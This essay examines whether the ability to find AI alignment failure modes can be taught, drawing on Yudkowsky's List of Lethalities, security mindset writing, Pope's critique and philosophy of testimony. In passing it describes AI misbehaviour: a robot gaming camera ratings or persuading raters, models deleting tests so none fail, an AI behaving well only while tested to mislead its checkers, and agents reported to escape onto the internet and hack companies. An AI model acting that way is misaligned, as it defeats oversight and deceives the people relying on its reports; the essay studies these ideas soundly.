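# Whether an understanding of AI alignment can be taught or must be worked out unaided

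## What the claim says

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. Much of the work is finding failure modes, which are specific ways a system or a safety plan can go wrong. Some writers, above all Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), hold that original work on alignment will come from people who can find the main failure modes without help, and that explaining them to everyone else produces few new researchers. If they are right, the number of such people limits how much original research gets done, and better textbooks or courses will not help much.

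Suppose a newcomer to the field proposes a way to train a household robot. Cameras film each room after the robot has cleaned it, people rate the footage, and training strengthens whatever behavior earned high ratings. A colleague points out that the robot could earn the same ratings by pushing the mess behind the sofa, where no camera looks. The newcomer adds cameras. The colleague then asks what would stop the robot from hanging a photograph of a tidy room in front of each lens. The newcomer had not thought of that, and proposes an alarm that sounds when anything comes near a camera. The alarm would not stop the robot from learning to talk the raters into generous scores.

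These repairs are all sensible, but they are all patching, which means fixing the one failure mode that someone pointed out and leaving its cause in place. The cause is that the ratings depend on what people see and hear, and a robot can change that in many ways without cleaning anything. The newcomer may lack only the general principle, which the colleague could state in a minute. But the newcomer may instead lack a habit that takes months of practice to build, or an aptitude that no amount of explaining would supply.

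The photograph in front of the lens is a simple example of a failure that Yudkowsky (2022) describes with a webcam in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. He argues that nobody knows how to score webcam images so that they score well only when the world is safe. An AI that pursues the score therefore has a reason to take control of whatever produces it. Mild cases have already occurred. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a reassessment that a user called lc posted on the web forum LessWrong in April 2026, recalled that earlier AI models sometimes deleted a program's tests so that none would fail, but said that current models do this less often.

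A second failure mode is an AI that behaves well only while someone is testing it. Yudkowsky describes an AI that understands its situation and chooses its visible behavior to mislead the people checking it, so they cannot tell whether it is safe by watching what it does. The same failure could also happen without any intent to deceive. *Why Corrigibility Is Hard and Important*, from the supplementary material to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, discusses corrigibility, which means that an AI system lets its makers correct it or shut it down without resistance. A model that learned to predict human writing might act like a corrigible AI in many tests, for reasons that would stop applying outside them, and its makers would see the same good results as they would from an AI that was actually corrigible.

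Yudkowsky's claim is about the people who needed someone to explain these examples to them, even though neither is hard to follow once explained.

### Points 39 and 41

*AGI Ruin*, usually called the List of Lethalities, appeared on LessWrong in June 2022. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) Its first 36 numbered points give reasons to expect that AI much smarter than people, built with anything like present methods, would kill everyone. The last seven are about the people working on the problem.

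An argument about feedback connects the two parts. Yudkowsky writes in point 37 that in most fields, a young optimist tries something, fails, and becomes a cynical veteran who can warn the next optimist. That cycle cannot happen if the first major failure kills everybody. He adds in point 3 that no authority exists to tell researchers which things they must get right. Somebody therefore has to foresee the failures without having experienced them.

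In point 39 he writes that he worked the problems out from "the null string", a programmer's term for a text with no characters in it. He finds it hard to be hopeful about getting real alignment work from anyone who sat waiting for someone else to persuade them. He calls the ability to notice lethal difficulties without such an argument "an opaque piece of cognitive machinery to me", and he does not know how to train it into others. He guesses that it has to do with security mindset, the habit of seeing how someone could make a system fail and distrusting the assumptions its safety depends on. He also mentions refusing to play out scripts and being able to operate in a field that is in chaos.

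Yudkowsky hedges this passage with "currently", "probably" and "I do not know how". He is reporting his own failure to teach something, and other people may teach it better. His failure is still some evidence that it is hard to teach, since he writes in point 41 that he tried very hard to replace himself before his health got worse. He does not describe what he tried.

Yudkowsky also had to qualify the phrase "null string" after a commenter called Vaniver objected that it did not fit Yudkowsky's own autobiographical essays. He amended it to a "nearly empty string of uncommon social inputs". Hans Moravec, Eric Drexler, Ed Regis, Vernor Vinge and Max More, who all wrote about future technology, had in effect told him that the subject was important to look at, although they had not argued him out of anything. So unprompted generation, which means finding a failure mode without hearing of it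 from anyone or being asked to look for it, has to include people whom others pointed toward the general area.

In point 41, Yudkowsky goes further and writes that reading the list cannot make somebody a core alignment researcher, which takes "the ability to spontaneously write it from scratch without anybody else prompting you". He grants that some of his analysis is certainly mistaken, so new basic work will include noticing and fixing the mistakes. He asserts that this takes the same ability as writing the list before he published it. Nobody else wrote it in the roughly five years he left it undone, and he concludes that he is the only person who can. He allows that others may have had the knowledge but lacked the skill to write it up, though he is not hopeful about this. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger disputed the premise in the comments.

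The claim depends mostly on the assertion that these two abilities are the same, and Yudkowsky gives no separate argument for it. They plausibly overlap a great deal, but a reader starts with 36 worked examples that the writer didn't have, and might well spot an error in the list without having been able to compose it.

*On AGI Ruin* (2022) is a long response to the list by Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who does not work in AI safety. He distinguishes reading the list from being able to recreate its arguments, and both from being able to generate similar arguments about matters it does not mention. The newcomer with the robot could probably repeat the objection about the sofa to someone else the next day and still not think of the photograph.

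### Three strengths of the claim

Readers can take claims of quite different strength from these two points:

- The weak claim: people understand a failure mode better if they work it out than if someone tells them.
- The moderate claim: original alignment research needs the ability to find failure modes unprompted, however the researcher acquired that ability.
- The strong claim: people who did not see the key failure modes until someone told them cannot truly absorb them, and will not do original alignment research.

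The weak claim has the least support in the text. Yudkowsky distinguishes agreeing with the list from writing it, which suggests that someone who only agrees is missing something, but he does not compare two ways of teaching the same person. Mathematics teachers already act on the weak claim when they set a problem before showing the solution. The claim supports changing how alignment is taught rather than giving up on teaching it.

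The moderate claim rests on the sentence in point 41 that equates fixing the list's flaws with having been able to write it. It is compatible with all of point 39, because somebody may be able to train an ability that Yudkowsky does not know how to train. Mowshowitz singles out what he calls "the bolder claim", that a person who could not have written something similar cannot usefully research AI safety. He reads this as advice to most researchers to stop, or to work first on becoming able to write such a document. The second option makes sense only if people can acquire the ability, so his reading fits the moderate claim, even though the bolder claim sounds like the strong one. He thinks the training "shouldn't be that hard", at least compared with the problem the trained people would then face, and suspects that few people have seriously attempted it.

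A reader gets the strong claim by combining the pessimism in point 39 about people who waited for an argument with the opening sentence of point 41. Together they come close to stating the half about research, though Yudkowsky words it as a lack of hope and allows for exceptions. The half about absorbing is largely inference, since he does not write that readers cannot understand the list. In point 40, on recruiting accomplished people from other fields, he concedes that young, talented and interested people who "have done their reading" have better odds of a core contribution than a random person. If the reading improves their odds at all, his view is weaker than the literal strong claim.

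A comment on lc's reassessment offers some evidence on the part of the claim about absorbing arguments. The commenter says they would not have come up with all the arguments that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano made against Yudkowsky, but agreed when they saw them and made the same predictions, which lc thinks have held up well. This is one person's recollection about forecasts of how AI would develop. It suggests that people can understand an argument they could not have produced well enough to reason with it, but it is not evidence that they go on to do original research.

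### Cause or sign

The strong claim also has two readings, which call for different evidence. The first is that hearing the answer does harm, because a person who learns of a failure mode from someone else loses the chance to find it and the understanding that finding it would have brought. The second is that hearing the answer is harmless, and needing it only shows that the person had less of the ability to begin with, much as an eye test reveals poor sight without causing it.

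Suppose one of two equally able students reads the list on the first day, and the other spends a month trying to write such a list before reading it. If hearing the answers causes weaker understanding, the second student should end up ahead. If needing to hear them is only a sign of weaker understanding, the two should finish level, and the gap that matters is between students who could have written the list and students who could not, however they are taught. A teacher should hold the list back for a while in the first case, but in the second can hand it out freely and should focus on finding the rare people who did not need it.

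Yudkowsky's wording better fits the reading that working it out unaided is a sign of ability. A person sits around waiting for an argument before hearing any explanation, and with the phrase "the same ability" he treats writing the list as a measure of the person. It would also be strange for him to publish the list, and to regret that nobody else had, if he believed that reading it spoils future researchers.

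The weak claim, by contrast, is about a cause. An experiment in which students learned more by working things out would support it, but would neither support nor weaken the strong claim if that claim is read as being about a sign. If researchers who discovered failure modes alone later did better work, that would fit either reading, because they may have been more capable from the start.

The sign also loses value as the explanations spread. An observer can usually find out whether a person heard about a failure mode from someone else, but not whether the person could have found it alone. In the early 2000s few explanations were in circulation, so a person who knew of the problems had quite possibly found some of them alone. By August 2026 the copy of *AGI Ruin* on GreaterWrong, a mirror of LessWrong, listed hundreds of later posts and comments that link to the essay, and an able student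 may now meet its main points before having a chance to discover them. Once able and less able people are equally likely to have heard these points first, having heard them is no evidence of how able someone is. Only failure modes that nobody has explained yet could still distinguish the two groups.

### The claim since 2022

MIRI's own version of the essay, last updated on May 21, 2025, stops numbering its points at 36 and replaces the seven points about the field with a few unnumbered paragraphs. These omit points 39 to 42 but keep the complaint that the field cannot recognize real progress and the line that in worlds that survive, key people take responsibility for finding flaws in their own plans. They also add a comparison with civil engineering that is absent from the 2022 points, saying that people who aim to build AGI put less diligence into looking for flaws in their plans than others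 put into double-checking an ordinary bridge. The comparison is a complaint about effort. Checking a bridge takes training and care, and engineering schools supply plenty of people who can do it.

A closing note describes this part of the essay as abridged but gives no reason. The cut should not count as a retraction. The GreaterWrong copy still included both points in August 2026. The missing passages are also the ones most concerned with Yudkowsky and the community around him, and an editor might drop those for a general audience regardless of merit.

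Neither Yudkowsky nor MIRI appears to have repeated, softened or withdrawn the two points in 2025 or 2026. Their recent writing has a different purpose. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, including Yudkowsky, 2025) aims to bring readers "up to speed" and calls for an aggressive policy response. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts how AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet and hacked other companies, and it offers a thousand free copies of the book because "we need all hands on deck". Someone could write all of this and still hold the strong claim, because a voter or an official can support a policy without being able to do alignment research.

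Critics have raised two main objections to the claim. The first is that nobody can test the standard. When Yudkowsky challenged readers to outdo a list of his in *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* (2022), Christiano guessed that the outcome would depend on taste. The second is that the standard would rule out ordinary teaching, which regularly gives people skills they would not have developed alone. Mowshowitz cites his own experience, saying that he once had no security mindset at all but picked some up from Yudkowsky's examples over the years.

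## The argument from computer security

Yudkowsky guesses in point 39 that noticing lethal problems unprompted has something to do with security mindset. The term comes from the cryptographer and computer security writer Bruce Schneier. In *The Security Mindset* (2008), Schneier recalls opening a toy ant farm with a friend. The box held a card on which the buyer wrote an address so that the company could mail the ants. The friend was surprised that ants could come by mail, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send a tube of live ants to anyone he named. When he learned about SmartWater, a liquid with a unique identifier that people paint on their valuables to prove ownership, he thought of painting it on someone else's valuables and then calling the police.

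Schneier thinks good security professionals cannot help seeing the world this way, while most people, including engineers, do not do it naturally. He has "often speculated" about how much of the habit is innate, and guesses that it is far easier to teach a subject such as cryptography or safecracking than to teach the mindset. He gives no data for the guess, and he is more hopeful in the rest of the essay. It discusses an undergraduate course at the University of Washington in which Tadayoshi Kohno was trying to teach the mindset by having students publish security reviews of everyday things. One student noticed that a car dealership had handed over her car after she gave only her last name. Schneier writes that there is nothing magical about the class, and that anyone can practice by looking at the world as an attacker would.

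Several readers objected to his contrast with engineers, who also think a lot about failure. One pointed out that a good engineer may choose a bolt weak enough to snap before it cracks the expensive casting it holds. Another, Pat Cahalan, answered that engineers mostly plan for floods and lightning, while security people plan for failures that someone causes on purpose. Emmett Shear, who wrote software and handled security at his own company, said he could switch between the two ways of thinking, but never on the same day.

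### Ordinary paranoia and deep security

*Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (Yudkowsky, 2017) splits security mindset into two skills. The essay is a dialogue between Amber, a philanthropist who wants a more reliable internet, and Coral, a security professional who mostly speaks for Yudkowsky.

Coral begins by explaining why attackers matter so much. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input can receive about 10²⁴⁰⁰ different inputs. Suppose that 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave. Random inputs arriving at a billion per second would take around 10²²⁹¹ seconds to hit one of these, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. An attacker who understands the program may find one quickly. Coral adds that the important part is optimization, not the attacker's hostility. Optimization here means any process that searches through possibilities and selects for particular outcomes. Yudkowsky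 can therefore apply the argument to AI, since training searches through possible programs and a capable AI searches through possible actions.

The people Coral calls happy innocents have neither skill. They imagine how their system will work and never ask how it might fail. A typical happy innocent invents a cipher that combines the data with a short password repeated over and over, which is very easy to break. If asked what could go wrong, he may say that a user who forgets the password will never recover the data, because the cipher is too strong. Prompting him does not help, because he cannot think like someone who wants to break the cipher.

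People with ordinary paranoia can imagine particular attacks and block each one. Deep security is the further skill of redesigning a system so that its safety rests on fewer assumptions. Yudkowsky says that this distinction is his own, and that security professionals use "security mindset" for both skills.

His main example is a file of passwords. A computer has to check what a user types at login, so a naive programmer stores everyone's password in a file. A programmer with ordinary paranoia imagines a thief reading the file and moves it to a protected part of the disk. That works until the thief finds a way to read the disk without going through the protection. Amber suggests encrypting the file. But the computer must be able to decrypt it, so the key has to be stored somewhere, and the thief can steal that too. Amber would hide the key in another place, behind separately written code,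 so that the thief has to steal two things. Coral asks why Amber doesn't encrypt the key as well, hide the key to that, and continue until there are seven keys.

Seven keys help very little, because one flaw may expose them all. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a thief has a one in ten chance of finding each key, and that finding one doesn't make the others easier to find. His chance of finding all seven is then one in ten million. But if he also has a one in a hundred chance of discovering a flaw that lets him read the whole disk, and so get the file and all seven keys at once, the real chance of a theft is about one in a hundred. That is a hundred thousand times what the programmer believed. An eighth key would make it ten times harder to find every key separately, but it wouldn't make the flaw any less likely to be discovered. It might even make a flaw more likely, since hiding another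 key takes more code, which could contain one.

Coral's answer is to store a one-way hash of each password instead of the password itself. The hash is the output of a function that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. When a user logs in, the computer hashes what the user typed and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who reads the entire disk gets only hashes, and typing a hash into the login box does not work. The thief can still hash a list of common passwords and look for matches, so the computer also adds a salt, a random string that differs for each user, before hashing. The thief then has to redo the guessing for every user. Coral would still protect the file in case the hash function turns out to be weak, but the system's security no longer depends entirely on keeping thieves from reading the disk.

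The newcomer with the household robot was in effect hiding keys, because each camera and alarm blocked only one trick. A robot that learned to persuade its raters to give it high scores would get past all of them.

Yudkowsky takes a second example from the blog Freedom to Tinker. Companies that did not want replies to their automated emails sent them from made-up addresses at donotreply.com. Somebody registered the domain and began to receive the replies, along with bounced messages that contained bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. A programmer with ordinary paranoia might have foreseen this and judged it unlikely. With deep security, the programmer would not have needed to foresee it, because noticing the assumption that replies go nowhere would have been enough reason to change the system, for instance by leaving the original text out of bounced messages.

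Commenters disagreed about how hard this was to see. AlexMennen thought ordinary paranoia should have been enough to catch it. Stuart Armstrong replied that so many people would not have missed it if it were as easy as it looks in retrospect. ChristianKl pointed out that the domain would receive plenty of email even if only one in ten thousand of the people who could make the mistake made it. The case therefore illustrates the method well but is weak evidence that the skill is rare.

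Yudkowsky briefly steps out of the dialogue to apply the method to AI. He had been discussing with someone how to track improvement inside a growing AI system, in case it made a breakthrough overnight with nobody watching. The other person thought such a fast gain unlikely. Yudkowsky replied that designers should build the system to suspend itself after a set amount of improvement until a programmer checks it, whether that amount takes a month or a millisecond, so that they do not have to guess the speed. He would also have it use only methods that an operator has already approved, so that safety does not depend on someone saying no in time.

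### From passwords to alignment researchers

Neither this dialogue nor its sequel lays out the inference to alignment research as a series of steps. A fair reconstruction is:

1. People who learn of a flaw from someone else tend to patch it and leave its cause in place.
2. A capable AI, or the process that trains it, searches widely enough to find flaws that the patches miss.
3. AI more capable than people is a new kind of system, so nobody can look up a list of best practices that covers its flaws.
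4. Someone on the project therefore has to supply flaws that nobody has listed.

Even if all of this is right, it supports only the moderate claim, since the person who finds the flaws may have been taught in a classroom how to find them. The strong claim also requires that people who do not look for flaws unprompted cannot learn to do so.

The premise about patching fits Amber, who responds to each objection by adding another hiding place. But Yudkowsky wrote Amber's lines, so they only illustrate his view. The password example also provides some evidence against the premise. Hashing is now standard, and most programmers who use it learned it from someone else and would probably not have invented it. Coral expects this, and asks people with ordinary paranoia to learn "the standard deeper ideas that are already known". A student who might only patch the system after hearing that the file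 was stolen may design a better one if the teacher also explains which assumption failed, at least on that problem. It is harder to determine whether the student then understands enough to handle a different problem.

The premise about novelty comes from the sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, also from 2017. Amber has invested in a company that plans to use drones to buy and sell goods in countries with poor markets. Coral says that for a simple product connected to the internet, a smart person with ordinary paranoia could look up the usual defenses, rely on software that professionals have already checked, and do tolerably well. But if the builders have to invent their own best practices, Coral says, ordinary paranoia "absolutely would not do it". Hiring an adviser would not be enough either, because the adviser would have to win an argument every time a precaution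 cost money. Coral wants experienced security people working full-time with high authority, including a cofounder.

This is the most convincing part of the argument. People can rely largely on a list of known flaws when it is nearly complete, but somebody has to extend it when it is short. AI has changed a great deal since 2017, and developers now have years of experience with deployed models, but that experience is less useful for failures that appear only when a system is more capable than the people checking it.

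The sequel also contains an early version of the strong claim. Mr. Topaz, who runs the drone company, dismisses Amber's worry about fraud by saying that of course nobody will program the drones to give money to just anyone. Coral concludes that Topaz is not showing even ordinary paranoia, and that people who do not show it "without external prompting" cannot do security at all. In the first dialogue, Coral already contrasts people who ask on their own how their cipher might break with people who wait for a prompt or demand an argument. Almost five years later, Yudkowsky makes nearly the same contrast about alignment researchers in point 39.

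Amber doubts that so many accomplished people could not learn the skill quickly once someone told them about it. Coral replies by pointing to websites that require capital letters and digits in passwords. They accept "Password1!" and reject a string of four random words, which is much harder to guess. Coral takes this as proof that people with deep security are rare and that executives and investors do not consult them. That may be true, but Amber's doubt was about what happens after people hear the explanation. On Coral's own account, either nobody told these executives that their login page was bad or they took offense and did not listen, so the websites are no evidence that people who listen still fail to learn.

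The websites may not be good evidence that the skill is rare. A commenter who had worked at a fraud-prevention consultancy suggested that banks lose a tolerable amount to fraud each year and sensibly decline to spend more on preventing it. John_Maxwell, who had taken a course in computer security before commenting on the first dialogue, also blamed incentives. He had worked at a company that suffered a major data breach, hired expensive consultants, and then failed to take a basic step that would have prevented the same flaw from recurring. Engineers do not get promoted for preventing attacks. If companies have little reason to care about security, their products will be insecure even if many of their staff could make them safer.

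Coral has one more argument against trying to teach Mr. Topaz, which gives the sequel its title. She puts the odds against his drones ending up secure at a million to one. Explaining a few tips might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to one, which is still hopeless. But the same improvement would raise another project's chance of success from 15 percent to about 47 percent. Whether modest teaching is worthwhile therefore depends on a project's initial odds, and Yudkowsky made up the million-to-one figure for the story.

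### How much training can do

The dialogues give training a larger role than their gloomy tone suggests. Coral says that talent in security "vastly benefits from training and practice", and compares it with programming, which some children pick up at age five from a page of examples and some adults struggle with at twenty-five. Even the gifted children get far better with practice. Coral thinks many professions involve skills of this kind and still manage to train people. Coral approves of courses in which students work out how to attack everyday systems, and of one professor's exam that asked for the first 100 digits of pi to make students find a way to cheat. These exercises train ordinary paranoia. Neither Schneier's essay nor the dialogues include measurements of how well such teaching works.

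For deep security, Coral can offer only one exercise, and expects it to fail. The student writes down why a system is safe, using only neutral statements of fact. For example, the student could write that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy and that no attacker gets more than a trillion tries. Fifty bits of entropy means that a password is as unpredictable as a random choice among 2⁵⁰ (about a quadrillion) possibilities, so if both statements are true, an attacker has at most about a one in a thousand chance of guessing a given password. The student can't write "the attacker can't guess the password", or "the password is too hard to guess", because "too hard" assumes the result the student is hoping for.

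The student then asks why anyone should believe the limit of a trillion. Coral breaks it into three statements: the system rejects attempts less than a second apart, the attack lasts less than a month, and the attacker opens fewer than 300,000 connections at once. Together, these allow just under 800 billion tries. A person can check or doubt each statement, and an attacker with a million hijacked computers would make the last one false.

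Amber gets stuck and apologizes for not being good enough. Coral replies "Not yet, anyway", and adds that Amber may never be good enough but that one failure does not show this. This is considerably milder than the verdict on Mr. Topaz. Yudkowsky closes the first dialogue by hoping that the exercise will help people who already have good ordinary paranoia and "some fairly mysterious innate talents". He does not estimate how many people have these. In the later discussion, one of his defenders conceded that Yudkowsky had given little evidence that the mindset is often untrainable, and said that Yudkowsky's aim was to bring the hypothesis to readers' attention.

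John_Maxwell suspected that deep security and ordinary paranoia lie on a continuum rather than being different kinds of thing. Exam scores in his course had a single peak, whereas he would have expected two if students either had the ability or lacked it. This is weak evidence, since an exam may mostly test knowledge, and students who choose such a course are not typical. He also broke the skill into parts that people can practice, such as reading code slowly for errors and keeping a list of general principles with examples of each. He worried that the essay, by presenting security mindset as something people either have or lack, could harm those who wanted to improve.

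A former security consultant called daozaich pointed out that even a site that salts and hashes its passwords correctly can lose them, because users still send the password itself at every login. A fake login page, malicious code on the real page, or a bug that leaks the server's memory can expose it. Daozaich sketched a system in which the user's browser proves that it knows the password without ever sending it. This removes an assumption that Coral's design keeps, much as Coral's design removed one of Amber's. Daozaich did not dispute Yudkowsky's division into two skills, but the example looks more like a series of steps than a single line between two kinds of mind. Daozaich also said that cryptographers had already solved this problem but that almost nobody used the solution, more because browser makers and websites had failed to coordinate than because anyone lacked insight.

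Another commenter, niconiconi, defended redundancy. Cryptographers can split a key into shares and give them to different people, so that a thief has to compromise most of the group. The Tor Project, which runs a network for anonymous browsing, encourages volunteers to use different operating systems so that one flaw does not affect every machine. If the defenses are independent, adding keys can be a deep solution, and the figure of one in ten million in the invented example would be roughly correct. Yudkowsky accepts redundancy as a backup, so he and niconiconi differ mainly over how much a designer can rely on it. A person still has to notice whether the defenses share a weakness, but that is a fairly specific skill to teach.

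A comment on the sequel describes someone who acquired the skill after his employer decided that security mattered. A large medical equipment company made one of its development managers head of security. He hired consultants, took training courses and went to hacker conferences, and after some years he could judge consultants' work and recruit real experts. The commenter thought this was the best way for a company to become competent. This is a single anecdote, and the manager may have had ordinary paranoia all along. Judging security work also takes less skill than inventing new defenses, but Coral had doubted that people without deep security could even recognize those who had it.

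### Whether machine learning resembles security

This argument assumes that alignment is similar enough to computer security for the comparison to hold, which the alignment researcher Quintin Pope disputed in 2023. He wrote that most people find the security mindset so strange because most fields are unlike security. He thinks machine learning is unlike any older field, and much more forgiving than cryptography or rocketry, the two fields Yudkowsky often compares it with. Researchers can join parts of two trained models without retraining them, or double a model's size and change nothing else, and the result usually works. By contrast, switching between two encryption methods halfway through a message would ruin it, and rockets explode if someone doubles the size of their fuel tanks at random.

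In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) similarly complain that Yudkowsky's recent book with Soares lacks the evidence its title leads a reader to expect. The three run an AI company, Mechanize, and so have a stake in the matter, though that does not make them wrong about the book.

Pope's more important reason is that nobody is trying to defeat the designer during training. If a security filter stops 99 percent of new attacks, an attacker who can keep trying will get through. When each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of success, 300 attempts give about a 95 percent chance of at least one success, and an attacker who learns from failures needs fewer. Pope considers a training method that produces an AI with acceptable values 99 percent of the time very close to a full solution, because the training process does not adapt to defeat the method. Users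 do attack finished models, and an AI with bad values would be an adversary too, but he argues that an AI that does not yet exist cannot interfere with the research meant to prevent it.

In the discussion below his post, Pope added that the real problem is building an AI that does not exploit flaws in its instructions, and that researchers had already made enormous progress on this with large pretrained models. Vaniver agreed that training is neutral, but replied that it searches for a program that scores well, and the designer chooses what counts as scoring well. He argued that if most such choices produce an AI that works against its makers, the designer needs a security mindset before training starts, when no AI is yet working against them. By then, they disagreed less about security than about how many of the possible choices lead to a dangerous AI.

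In the first dialogue, Coral partly anticipates the objection by saying that optimization matters more than having an adversary. The LessWrong post *where does adversarial pressure come from* gives an example of pressure arising without an enemy. Developers may delete something harmful from the training data, but a clever enough system can use the gap to infer what was removed. The developers would then be better off with a less capable system, which the post treats as the mark of an adversarial situation.

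Pope's 99 percent is the chance that the finished AI has acceptable values. A method that good would be a remarkable achievement, though a 1 percent chance of disaster is still high. The figure would be less reassuring if it meant that the AI behaves well in 99 percent of situations, because the AI or its users might seek out the other 1 percent. Pope replies that no human behaves well in every possible situation either, and that a decent person tries to avoid situations that would make them act badly. He expects an AI with decent values to do the same.

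He also says that larger models become more robust, and counts this in machine learning's favor. That may be true on average, but *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organization FAR.AI, cites work showing that attackers could exploit even superhuman game-playing systems such as AlphaZero. It warns that performance against the worst inputs may continue to lag behind average performance. Some security specialists also see a resemblance between the fields. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini presented the history of his own field, which studies attacks on AI models, as a cautionary tale for alignment researchers.

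Pope's last objection bears most directly on who can find failure modes. In security, breaking things is a good way to show expertise because everyone can see whether the break worked, but alignment researchers often cannot tell. In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed giving AI systems an innate love of humans by rewarding them when people looked and sounded happy. Yudkowsky objected that such an AI might fill the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. Pope doubts that the plan would work, but he does not think Yudkowsky's objection breaks it, because the objection relies on disputed beliefs about what rewards do to an AI. A commenter on the LessWrong post *I believe the security mindset is inappropriate for AI* similarly complained that in real security only demonstrated failures get credit, and that almost none of the failures proposed for AI had been demonstrated outside toy systems.

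That complaint is less convincing now, since the OpenAI agents that got onto the internet and hacked other companies were not toys. Pope's point is harder to dismiss. A student who finds a hole in a login page can prove it by logging in. There is no such test when a student predicts how an AI far more capable than its makers would fail, so other researchers have to judge from the argument alone whether it describes a real failure mode or just a plausible story.

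## Whether understanding can be passed on by telling

According to the strong claim, people who had to hear about a failure mode from someone else cannot truly absorb it. Philosophers have long debated the more general question of whether one person can pass on understanding to another by telling them things, as they can pass on a phone number.

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates asks a slave boy who has never studied geometry to find a square with twice the area of one whose sides are two feet long. The original covers four square feet, so the boy needs eight. He first doubles the side to four feet, which gives sixteen. He then tries three feet, which gives nine, and admits that he doesn't know. Socrates arranges four copies of the original into a larger square and draws a diagonal across each copy so that the diagonals enclose a tilted square in the middle. The tilted square consists of four half-squares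 of two square feet each, so its area is eight square feet.

Socrates insists that he has taught the boy nothing and has only asked questions. This is hard to accept, since Socrates introduced the diagonals. The boy checked each step for himself, but he did not come up with the idea unaided. Socrates also doesn't think the boy has knowledge yet. He says that the boy's new opinions are like a dream, and that the boy would have to answer the same questions many times and in many ways before he knew the matter properly. So even in Plato's best-known example of learning, much of the work comes after the teacher has shown the answer.

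### Seeing it for oneself

The modern debate grew out of another of Plato's dialogues, the *Theaetetus*, in which a lawyer persuades a jury of the truth about a robbery that none of the jurors saw. Socrates says that the jurors have a true belief but not knowledge. He points out that the lawyer has too little time to teach them, which suggests that a longer trial might give them knowledge. But he also says that only an eyewitness can know what happened, in which case no trial would be long enough. This second claim seems false of ordinary knowledge, because people learn what happened from witnesses all the time.

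Myles Burnyeat, a historian of ancient philosophy, discussed this puzzle in *Socrates and the Jury* (1980). He and several other scholars came to think that Plato's word *epistēmē*, which translators usually render as "knowledge", is closer to understanding. Grimm (2019), in *Transmitting Understanding and Know-How*, quotes Burnyeat's conclusion: "Understanding is not transmissible in the same sense as knowledge is." In a later paper Burnyeat gave the example of a schoolboy who learns that certain propositions prove a theorem. The boy can know this because his teacher said so and still not see how the propositions hang together, and seeing that is "something one can only do for oneself". Not every scholar agreed. Jonathan Barnes argued in 1980, in a paper with the same title as Burnyeat's, that testimony can transmit understanding. (Philosophers use "testimony" for anything one person tells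 another, in court or out of it.)

The epistemologist Linda Zagzebski holds one of the strictest views. *On Understanding and Testimony* (Malfatti, 2019) quotes a passage in which she says that one person can give another understanding only indirectly. A good teacher can sometimes "recreate the conditions that produce understanding" and hope that the student will acquire it too.

Alison Hills gives the most detailed account of what the student has to acquire. In *Understanding Why* (2016), she treats understanding as a set of abilities. Suppose that one fact, q, is the reason for another fact, p. Someone who understands why p is true believes that q is the reason and can usually:

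- follow another person's explanation of why p is true;
- give the explanation in their own words;
- conclude that p is true, or probably true, when given q;
- name q as the reason when given p;
- do both of these last things for a similar but different pair of facts.

The newcomer with the household robot had the first two abilities but lacked the last, and so missed the photograph in front of the lens. Hills thinks testimony is normally not enough to produce such abilities. She compares them with swimming and riding a bicycle, where an expert's advice can help only when combined with practice.

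Burnyeat, Zagzebski and Hills all hold that learners must do some of the work themselves, but not that they must do it before anyone tells them the answer. Burnyeat's schoolboy has the whole proof in front of him and then tries to see how it fits together. Zagzebski's good teacher already knows what she hopes the student will see. Hills's swimmer gets advice and then practices. A reader who spends a month trying to explain each point in the List of Lethalities and apply it to new systems is doing what these philosophers ask for. The pessimists about telling therefore give little support to the strong claim, under which it already counts against this reader that someone else supplied the list.

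The abilities Hills describes also fall short of what Yudkowsky wants. Each starts from something the person has been given, such as an explanation, a fact to explain or a reason to draw conclusions from. A person could have all of them and never look at a new robot and wonder what could go wrong. So someone could fully understand a failure mode, by the standard of a philosopher skeptical about testimony, and still be unable to find the next one unprompted.

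### What the listener brings

Other philosophers think people pass on understanding all the time. Grimm was waiting for an Underground train to King's Cross when a voice announced that a passenger's illness had delayed it and that a bus would leave from the street above. Everyone on the platform then understood why the train was late and how to get to King's Cross, and went upstairs to the bus. Grimm thinks the debate has gone wrong by comparing easy facts with hard subjects such as quantum mechanics. A difficult fact can be just as hard to pass on. If Carlo tells Robin that phonemes can take variant allophones, Robin learns nothing unless he already knows some linguistics.

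Grimm uses a corkscrew to illustrate what counts as transmission. If he hands someone a working corkscrew, he has given them a corkscrew. If he hands them a box of parts, it is much less clear that he has, because they still have to put it together. He argues that telling people something, even a plain fact, always leaves them some assembly to do, and that the better prepared they are, the less they have to do. An unprepared listener may find it impossible.

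Kenneth Boyd had reached a similar conclusion in 2017. Malfatti reports that he argued speakers can transmit understanding at least when it is "easy" for the listener, whose background knowledge makes the connections obvious as soon as the missing information arrives. Hazlett, in *Understanding and Testimony*, gives an example of understanding that takes hardly any effort. A man comes home to find his pillow in tatters and his dog nibbling on a scrap of it, and he understands at once what happened. Hazlett also points out that nobody can believe a fact on another person's behalf, so being unable to understand on another's behalf does not distinguish understanding from belief.

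An obvious objection is that these examples are trivial, because the passengers understood very little about the delay, not even what the illness was or how it stopped the train. Grimm answers that a person who passes on a mild case of flu has still passed on the flu. That is a fair answer to someone who says understanding can't be transmitted, but it is less helpful for alignment, where the worry is that people who are taught by telling will understand only a little.

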